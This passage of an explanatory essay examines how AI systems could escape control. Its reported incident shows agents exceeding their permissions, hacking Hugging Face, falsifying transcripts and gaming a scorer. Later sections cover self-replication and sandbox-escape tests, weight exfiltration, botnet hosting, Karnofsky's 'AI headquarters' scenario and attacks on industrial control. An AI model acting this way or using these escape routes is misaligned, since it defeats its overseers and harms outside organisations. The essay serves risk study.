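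Other experiments could crash an agent or ruin its chance of passing, and agents volunteered for them. When one volunteer tried to trigger a restart of its own sandbox and fell silent, the others waited about ten minutes and then told everyone not to repeat the test. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for those that were nearly out of time and sometimes pressured them. One recruiter reminded a hesitant agent of its promise and said the result would save "hundreds".

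Wijk and colleagues did not notice any of the free-riding that Olson's theory predicts in large groups, but the agents had unusually little reason to free-ride because most of them needed the same cheat. Those that volunteered to give up their own tasks often had little to lose. Many thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the calculated flag, and one reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The incident shows that copies will cooperate without instructions when their interests overlap this much, but it gives little evidence of how they would behave if they had a lot to lose by cooperating.

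### Where coordination failed

The agents invented rules to avoid getting in one another's way. An agent could ask the others to hold off, claim ownership of a job or veto a plan. The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, an agent waited for a job's absent owner, announced that it would take over, and acted only after nobody objected. But another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied. Others ignored requests to pause, and agents overwrote one another's work.

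Any agent could post under any name, which also caused problems. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted, 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. They had posted 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Believing in a scorer that did not exist was a much more serious mistake. An agent that had calculated a flag only had to submit it to pass, but submitting it ended the run, so no agent could come back and report that it had worked. Hundreds of copies read the same paper, or heard about it from one another, and drew the same wrong conclusion. The extra copies gave the group more labour and patience, but no independent check on its reasoning. Nothing on the board corrected the mistake, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise the agents'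 scores.

OpenAI and the outside investigators seem to disagree about the falsified transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The false entries were small, obvious tests, and Wijk and colleagues point out that more skilful tampering would have been harder to spot.

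### Doubts, and silence towards people

Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought it had no permission to touch Hugging Face, but resumed when a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization.

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and left, and reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The agents also showed some restraint during the attack. One asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email was the one that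 had found the leaked Hugging Face credentials.

No agent is known to have warned a person. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. The agents decided that reporting was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised the problem on the board instead. More than a thousand agents had the chance to warn someone, so their failure to do so matters for any plan that relies on AIs to report one another.

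The agents worked hard to get past automated security checks and fool the scorer, but they rarely tried to hide from people, and their reasoning seldom mentioned human investigators. In one exception, an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics.

Both findings depend on AI reading the transcripts, many of which run to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. It could have missed some deception or a few more agents that considered warning someone. It is less likely to have missed a warning that reached someone, because OpenAI's staff would presumably know about it.

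### Warning shot or security failure?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that models like its own now make loss of control possible. It paused some training while it tightened security. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the incident as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did things that would be serious crimes if a person did them. According to Axios, researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

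Others blame the people in charge. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness and that no agent went "rogue", since systems taking a hacking test are supposed to hack. The social scientist Hannes Cools told AP News, in remarks quoted by Governance Intelligence, that switching off safeguards was a human decision. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents did not need the service through which they escaped. The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to an incident like this. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticized the company for presenting the incident as something other than negligence.

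There is strong evidence that OpenAI was sloppy. It gave persistent agents impossible tasks, connected their sandboxes to a shared service and left the test running after an alert. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

But Newport wrote before the August reports, which do not fit his account of agents simply doing what the test required. The instructions allowed agents to use one flaw in one program. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them with separate tasks organized themselves once they had the chance.

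OpenAI considers the circumstances unusual and has some evidence for this. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. But even rare behaviour will occur in a large population. A hundredth of 700 attackers is seven, and it took only one agent to start the main board and one to find the Hugging Face credentials. The number of attackers might fall even further, though, because agents in this incident led one another to join.

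The incident supports the argument for catastrophic risk by providing evidence that copies can coordinate without a plan, move faster than the people responding to them, and get into another organization's computers. It provides much less evidence that they could keep what they gain. These agents were trying to pass a test, and most made little effort to avoid human attention. People missed many signs even when the agents were conspicuous, so agents that tried to stay hidden might have lasted longer. Neither report describes any agent trying to copy its own weights to a computer outside OpenAI. The agents gained access to other companies' systems, but the models behind them were still running on OpenAI's hardware, where responders could shut them down.

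## Could an AI keep running on computers its developers do not control?

A developer can stop every copy that runs on its own machines, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Once a copy runs on someone else's computer, people have to find it and then get the owner, the hosting company or a government to act, and any copy they miss can start more.

An agent could escape partway by keeping its instructions and notes on a rented server and sending requests to its developer's model over the internet, as any customer's program does. It could survive the loss of one account, but the developer would still be running the model and, once it recognized the requests, could refuse them. To be fully independent, an AI needs a copy of its weights, suitable chips, money, an identity that providers accept, and a way to keep itself running.

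### What makes independence hard

Leading developers keep their weights secret, and the size of the files helps to protect them. Some frontier models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up five terabytes, which would take 67 minutes to send at ten gigabits a second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits a second, sending them would take more than four days, and someone might notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data for this reason. An AI could avoid the problem by installing a published model instead of itself, but that model would probably be weaker and might not share its goals.

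Running the model requires enough memory to hold the file. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding five terabytes would take 63 chips, and the model would need more memory to work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a cloud price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, so 63 would cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year. The chips would also need very fast connections to one another. Compressing the weights or using newer chips would reduce the number needed, and one cluster could serve many copies at once, but an escaped frontier model would still need a small data centre to run. By contrast, a model with 27 billion weights runs on a single older chip for $1 to $2 an hour.

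The AI would have to earn money to rent servers, or steal computing time. Banks and cloud companies check who their customers are, but Karnofsky points out in his Cold Takes essay that people can rent servers from Amazon without appearing in person, so an AI might pose as a customer or have a human ally sign up. It could still lose access later, because hosting companies close accounts when customers stop paying or attract complaints, and the owner of a hijacked machine may reinstall its software. To keep running, the AI would need spare copies, and would have to replace lost ones at least as fast as people removed them.

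### The "AI headquarters"

In Karnofsky's scenario, most of the AIs' servers are initially in a few places, which people could attack or shut down if the AIs' intentions became obvious. The AIs therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property they control where they can run servers, do research and build military equipment.

Karnofsky suggests several ways AIs could get a headquarters. Human allies, won over by promises or threats, could buy the property and rent the servers, so that on paper everything belonged to people. AIs inside a company might exploit security holes to appear to work on its projects while using its servers for their own. AIs that already operated large numbers of drones might defend some territory or make a deal with a government. The headquarters could then pay for its own growth. Karnofsky thinks people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack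 many small countries, especially if they could not tell how dangerous it was.

Getting help from human allies looks like the most plausible way for an AI to keep running on computers its developers do not control, because criminals already use front companies to hide who owns things. Deceiving an AI company about what its own servers are doing would be harder to sustain, because the company expects the servers it powers to do useful work.

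Karnofsky also suggests that a huge population of AI copies could fit into a small space, perhaps underground, but this is doubtful on present hardware. He puts the requirement at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy, so a million copies would need about 100,000 H100s. With cooling, these would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. The power company would notice an installation of that size, though it might mistake it for an ordinary data centre.

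Karnofsky's second case is a "dry tinder" world, with few AIs and plentiful computers. In it, a single AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts making money, which pays for more servers. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting computers to trade on financial markets. Karnofsky considers this world in many ways more dangerous than one full of AIs, because the escaped AI would have little competition for servers.

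AI companies now compete hard for chips, so an escaped AI would find less idle hardware today than in the world he describes. But a collapse in demand, or a law that restricted the use of AI but not the hardware, could leave much of that hardware idle. Anyone who wants to slow AI down for safety would then also have to track the unused chips.

### Twelve thousand copies on hijacked computers

An AI might avoid paying rent by taking over other people's machines. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a single mind could run 12,000 copies of itself this way. His largest figure for a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, was 350,000 machines. For their speed, he used Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. Its 290,000 active machines together did about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. He supposed that future PCs would be 100 times as fast and that a mind would need 10¹³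 FLOP per second:

350,000 × (100 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 290,000) ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 12,000

Each copy would occupy about 29 PCs. Sotala calls the estimate relatively conservative but also cites a study in which botnets rarely had an effective size above a few thousand machines. A botnet of 3,000 machines could run only about 100 copies.

He was too cautious if only arithmetic speed is considered. One top gaming graphics card now does around 10¹⁴ operations a second, enough for ten of his minds. But today's models depend at least as much on memory and fast connections. Folding@home works because each computer can spend hours on its own piece of the problem before reporting back. A language model has to pass every token through all its layers in order. A model with five trillion one-byte weights would need at least 313 PCs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. If data took 50 milliseconds to travel from each PC to the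 next, every token would take about 16 seconds, and a page of 500 tokens would take more than two hours. The PCs could work on hundreds of pages at the same time, but each page would still take that long.

Small models fit Sotala's scenario better. Nolan describes how Anthropic researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but slowly. At 15 boxes per copy, a botnet of 350,000 boxes could run about 23,000 copies. That is nearly twice Sotala's figure, but the model is far less capable than the human-level mind he was considering.

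### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025. It divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks, which cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families.

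UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares models on 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models reached more than 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. But the tasks were simplified and separate, and AISI thought models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

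Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a second computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered a query. The Qwen models, which have published weights, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model.

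| Model | Refused the task | Success rate when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% |

The models often gained control of the target but failed to produce a working copy. Opus 4.5 gained full control in all 37 attempts that it did not refuse and started the copied model in 26 of them, but only six of those copies responded. The larger Qwen model gained control in 30 of 47 attempts and produced nine working copies. Most of its remaining break-ins failed when one agent handed the copying over to a second, which often never started or could not find the model's files.

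Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B began on a machine in Canada with a single instruction and spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was not typical. In separate trials of the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With only one attempt at each stage, about one chain in a thousand would produce all three copies, though a real agent could keep trying.

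The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and no monitoring, and the instructions told the agent where to find the flaw. The cybersecurity expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with both a usable flaw and enough AI chips, which they did not test. But they point out that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion.

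*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested an AI-driven worm that had to find its own way through an isolated network of 33 machines, built to imitate a company's. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, according to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after its model's training data ended. But the network was deliberately vulnerable, and the worm's copies all used a shared pool of AI chips instead of setting up their own models. In a separate test of that step, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded. Ordinary defences, such as installing security fixes, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing a network into sealed parts, would still block such a worm's routes.

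In October, Anthropic's researchers asked whether a worm could operate without data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Nolan reports that, among the open-weight models tested, only the larger GLM-5.2 completed the whole process on a simulated network, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, small models' success at one stage rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

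Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the test software launched the AI programs and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. He is right that nobody has yet shown that a model small enough for a TV box can spread by itself. Even if one could, Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would take two months to grow from one device to a million, which would give defenders far more time than the Slammer worm did. But the copies would be difficult to remove because no central server would control them.

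All of these experiments measured the models' ability to spread, because the models had instructions to do so. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests by the end of 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

### Could escaped copies become numerous?

The argument for catastrophe depends on a population of copies large enough to gather real power, since a few dozen would only be a nuisance. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines whether such a population could arise. In its scenario, a model's weights are stolen or published, and some copies end up working for themselves. They earn money, perhaps from email fraud, buy or rent more chips, and spread across many hidden clusters so that the authorities cannot find them all. METR saw no decisive barrier to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of humans.

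The world will have enough chips to run a million human-equivalents, which by Li and Bye's estimate would need less than 1% of the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027. Paying for the chips is harder. By Karnofsky's figure, a million copies would need 100,000 H100s, which would cost $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion a year to rent at the cloud prices above. To cover that, the copies would need roughly as much money as all the losses from business email fraud that the FBI recorded in 2023, about $2.9 billion. Fraud might support tens of thousands of copies, but a million would probably need to earn most of their money in ordinary markets.

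Escaped copies of an AI that worked for pay would have to compete with companies running similar models. Sotala, following the economist Robin Hanson, expects people to keep copying digital workers until the wage a copy can earn falls to the cost of its hardware. An escaped copy would then earn just enough to keep running, with nothing left to buy more hardware. It would probably also pay more for its hardware than a large company does, and would lose machines whenever someone discovered it. Stolen computing time would help, as would any skill that other AIs lacked. An AI that escaped while it was well ahead of every public model could therefore grow much faster than an escaped copy of a model that anyone could rent.

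A model's size also limits how many copies could run. One contributor to a discussion of *ai 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a fictional scenario about escaped AIs, had expected larger effects but concluded that a model roughly at human level on many tasks would be too big for more than a few million instances to run. A few million skilled workers would still outnumber the staff of any AI company, but they would be far fewer than the population Karnofsky describes, which is comparable to humanity's.

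### Containment inside the laboratory

A secret model has to get past its developer's security before it can run anywhere else. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its models will leave a sandbox when they can. Each model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help, such as a file or a password. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) says that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios and that the model is never asked or permitted to leave.

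The newest Claude models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without a reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The security site Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%. Those figures are probably higher because they include uses that had some justification.

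Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. With two further safeguards, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic does not fully know why its newer models behave better. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

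Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's initial search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

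AISI had a similar problem in a hacking test of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. Breaking into a computer is only one part of operating independently, but Air and colleagues' experiments suggest that models already do it fairly well.

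A model could also run without permission on its developer's own machines, so it would not have to move terabytes of weights. METR studied this possibility, called a rogue deployment, at leading AI companies in the spring of 2026. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, argues that models might try it simply because training rewards them for completing tasks by any means they can find, including taking more computing power. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR's researchers did not think the models they studied could hide such behaviour on a large scale. A small rogue deployment may be easier to hide, but the developer owns the machines and can shut it down once someone finds it.

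Outsiders know least about the strongest models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely, though some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. Axios gave no escape rates to compare with the Siren results. Keeping such a model internal stops customers from misusing it but, as Anthropic said in response, does not make it safe. The model may still work every day on the company's own network, closer to its weights than any customer's agent would be.

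### Copies beyond recall

None of this security matters for a model whose weights are already public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The company could withdraw the weights, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

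AISI notes that developers cannot patch weaknesses in weights they no longer host, and that users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A person who wanted such a model to spread on its own could give it money, an account and instructions to do so, supplying most of what an escaped AI would have to obtain for itself.

At the end of 2025, AISI estimated that open models, which anyone can run, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, keeping a frontier model's weights secret delays the arrival of an open model with similar ability by less than a year. That delay still gives defenders time to use the stronger closed models to find and fix security holes before open models can exploit them.

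## How could AI come to control power grids, finance and factories?

An AI running on hidden servers does not yet control anything that people depend on. It might gain control of power stations, banks and factories by hacking the computers that run them. People might also hand over control, because an AI that runs a factory well saves them money. A handover could happen while the AI was still running on its developer's machines.

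### Control that people hand over

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay by Duncan Sabien for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that we should expect people to hand control to AI. Businesses connect the best AI they can afford to anything it can improve. An AI able to threaten all of humanity would presumably be the most capable in existence, and therefore the most useful, so it will probably already be running much of the economy by the time it is dangerous. Sabien expects that people "won't even try" to keep it out.

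One of Sabien's examples is a DeepMind system that cut the energy Google used to cool its servers by 40% in 2016. That system only made recommendations, which people carried out. Operators found this took too much effort, so by 2018 Google had let the software adjust the cooling directly, a change that fits the argument even better. Google limited what the software could do, and operators could take back control at any time.

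Sabien illustrates the commercial pressure with two trading firms that use equally good AIs. A careful firm employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while its rival follows the AI blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the rival earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. For example, if each AI finds 1,000 trades a day worth an average of $100 each, and the careful firm's team can check only 50, the careful firm makes $5,000 a day and its rival makes $100,000. Checking then pays only if it prevents losses averaging more than $95,000 a day.

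Losses of that size do happen. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software that lost about $460 million in 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the company. At $95,000 a day, earning that back would take 19 years.

Firms can also use a second program to enforce limits as fast as the AI trades, an option that Sabien's example leaves out. When American share prices collapsed within minutes on 6 May 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Such limits catch an order that is too large or a price that has moved too far. The careful firm's team might have noticed a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking trades, but these limits would probably miss it.

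The link between the most capable AI and the most widely used one is also weaker than Sabien suggests. The strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly not for sale. An agent that runs a warehouse also has only the permissions its operator gave it. Even if one model ran half the economy, its control would be split among instances in thousands of companies. To use that control against people, the instances would have to coordinate across those companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were all taking the same test and shared a message board.

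### Losing influence without a hostile AI

In Sabien's account, the danger comes from an AI that uses the position people have given it to pursue its own goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI ever tried to take power.

The argument starts with why these systems serve people. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy but also, less obviously, because economies and governments need people's work. Wages and other payments for labour account for about 60% of American output, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AIs did the work, that reason would weaken, and companies would depend less on what ordinary people could afford.

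Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push everyone in this direction, much as it does in Sabien's example. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not. People also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to go back to human workers. If voters object, companies can spend some of their profits from AI on changing the law or public opinion.

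People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose the economy becomes ten times as large while the share of output that reaches people falls from 60% to 10%. Their total income rises by two-thirds, but 90% of output now goes to purposes other than meeting their needs. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

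States that rely on oil revenue partly test the claim about governments, since they too can raise money without taxing much labour. Many of them are undemocratic, which fits the claim. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. The test is only partial because oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and engineers, and AI might eventually replace those too.

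The theory also depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while AI still needed human help with a third of the work in most jobs, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

Gradual disempowerment would be a different kind of catastrophe from a takeover, but it would make a takeover easier, because the economy would already be running without people if an AI did act against them.

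### How much have people handed over?

Several surveys measure how widely American businesses and workers use AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest Census Bureau figure for businesses, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, describes what companies used AI for between November 2025 and January 2026.

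| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Business establishments that use AI (Lichtenberg) | 25.0% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | 16% |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53% |
| AI-using firms that use it in three or fewer business functions (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 57% |
| AI-using firms that use it only to assist with tasks (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 66% |
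| Firms where AI has led to fewer jobs (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 2% |

The surveys do not support Sabien's suggestion that people are arguably already as dependent on AI as Americans were on electricity in 1931. About two-thirds of American homes had electricity by then, and most factory machinery ran on it. Today three-quarters of establishments do not use AI, and most firms that use it have kept people in charge of the work.

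But AI use is growing, and it varies by industry. The Census figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. It cannot show a longer trend because the Census Bureau revised its main questions in November 2025 (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Among employees, daily use is 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven other industries.

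A count of businesses is also a poor guide to who controls the things people depend on, because a few grid operators and exchanges matter more than 100,000 restaurants.

**Power grids.** Conventional software already adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, and automatic switches cut off faulty lines faster than any person could. AI mostly advises control-room operators. *Market Insight*, a report on grid operations by the consultancy Verdantix, describes a rule that AI must strengthen operators' control, not replace it, and finds that AI is rarely used to control grids autonomously in real time. The American power industry's research institute, EPRI, offers a tool that ranks alarms and answers operators' questions in plain English (EPRI 2026). Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar tool from a US national laboratory. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*,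 by the software vendor OATI, reports that at a 2026 conference, California's grid operator and others discussed what they had learned from using such systems.

An AI that only advises human operators can still do harm. In August 2003, alarm software failed at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, and for more than an hour its operators did not know they were missing warnings. So they did not act as power lines failed one after another, and the blackout that followed cut off some 50 million people. An AI that decided which alarms operators saw could hide warnings on purpose, even if it could not operate any switches itself.

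**Finance.** Programs place most orders on American stock markets, and people supervise them with limits and emergency switches. Most of these programs are narrow and could not plan anything beyond a trade. Handing their work to general-purpose agents would be a further step. Many finance workers use AI every day, but that does not show that firms have taken this step.

In early 2022, an AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation unit at a chemical plant for 35 days, making adjustments without human intervention. It controlled only one process, within fixed safety limits, which is far from running a factory. The plant's owner later adopted the system permanently.

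The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a human decision for each shot. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen, because jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. In both cases, people gave up some control because the weapon would often fail if it had to wait for their commands.

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work over to AI. Anthropic said Claude had written more than 90% of its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People can still review that code and decide whether to use it. But a model that writes most of its developer's software has a better chance of hiding a flaw in the systems meant to contain it than a model that advises a power company.

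### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the argument for self-driving cars, which is that once a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, more people die if we refuse to use it.

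Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month, he said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first. This argument parallels the example of the two trading firms. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI.

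Executives at rival companies took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting an AI govern society from letting it do a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making different products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that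 Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it would not prevent the handover that Sabien describes, in which nobody votes to let AI govern. A bank automates its loans, a hospital its admissions and an army its air defences, and each can say it is automating a task. Amodei did say that building the next generation of AI needs meaningful human supervision, and he accepted that society might have to slow or stop automation that destroyed too many jobs. Neither limit would stop companies from becoming dependent on AI for other work.

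### Control that an AI seizes

To damage a machine, software has to reach the device that controls it. In most industrial plants, this device is a *programmable logic controller*, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, motors or switches many times a second. Operators supervise these controllers from a control room, whose computers often have some connection to the company's office network. An attacker typically gets into the office network first, perhaps with a stolen password, then looks for a way into the control network and sends commands to the equipment.

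In December 2015, attackers used this route against three Ukrainian electricity distributors. After spending months inside the companies' networks, they took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers, which cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They could not keep control of the grid, because workers drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours.

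Physical damage usually takes more knowledge of the target. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin at harmful speeds while showing operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm most likely arrived on a USB drive. Its makers had built it for one arrangement of equipment, and it did no comparable damage to the many other industrial computers it infected.

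Much of industry's protection against attack comes from the variety of its control systems. Plants keep controllers for 20 years or more, buy them from different manufacturers and modify them over time, sometimes without updating the diagrams. An attack that works at one water plant may therefore fail at another. Many sites also have hand-operated valves, or mechanical relief valves that open under pressure regardless of software commands.

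Old equipment is also easier to attack, because many old controllers carry out any command they receive without requiring a password. Their main defence is that few attackers can reach them, and few of those who do understand the machinery. AI could weaken this defence considerably, because 10,000 copies of a system could study 10,000 plants at once, while human attackers have to pick a few. But the copies would still have to work out what the plants' diagrams left out, and they could not safely test an attack without a replica of the plant.

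The attack on Hugging Face and the experiments with AI-driven worms show that AI can get through the first stage of an industrial attack, at least against poorly defended companies. But they involved ordinary computers, so they provide little evidence about how well an AI could control a turbine.

#### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

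On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

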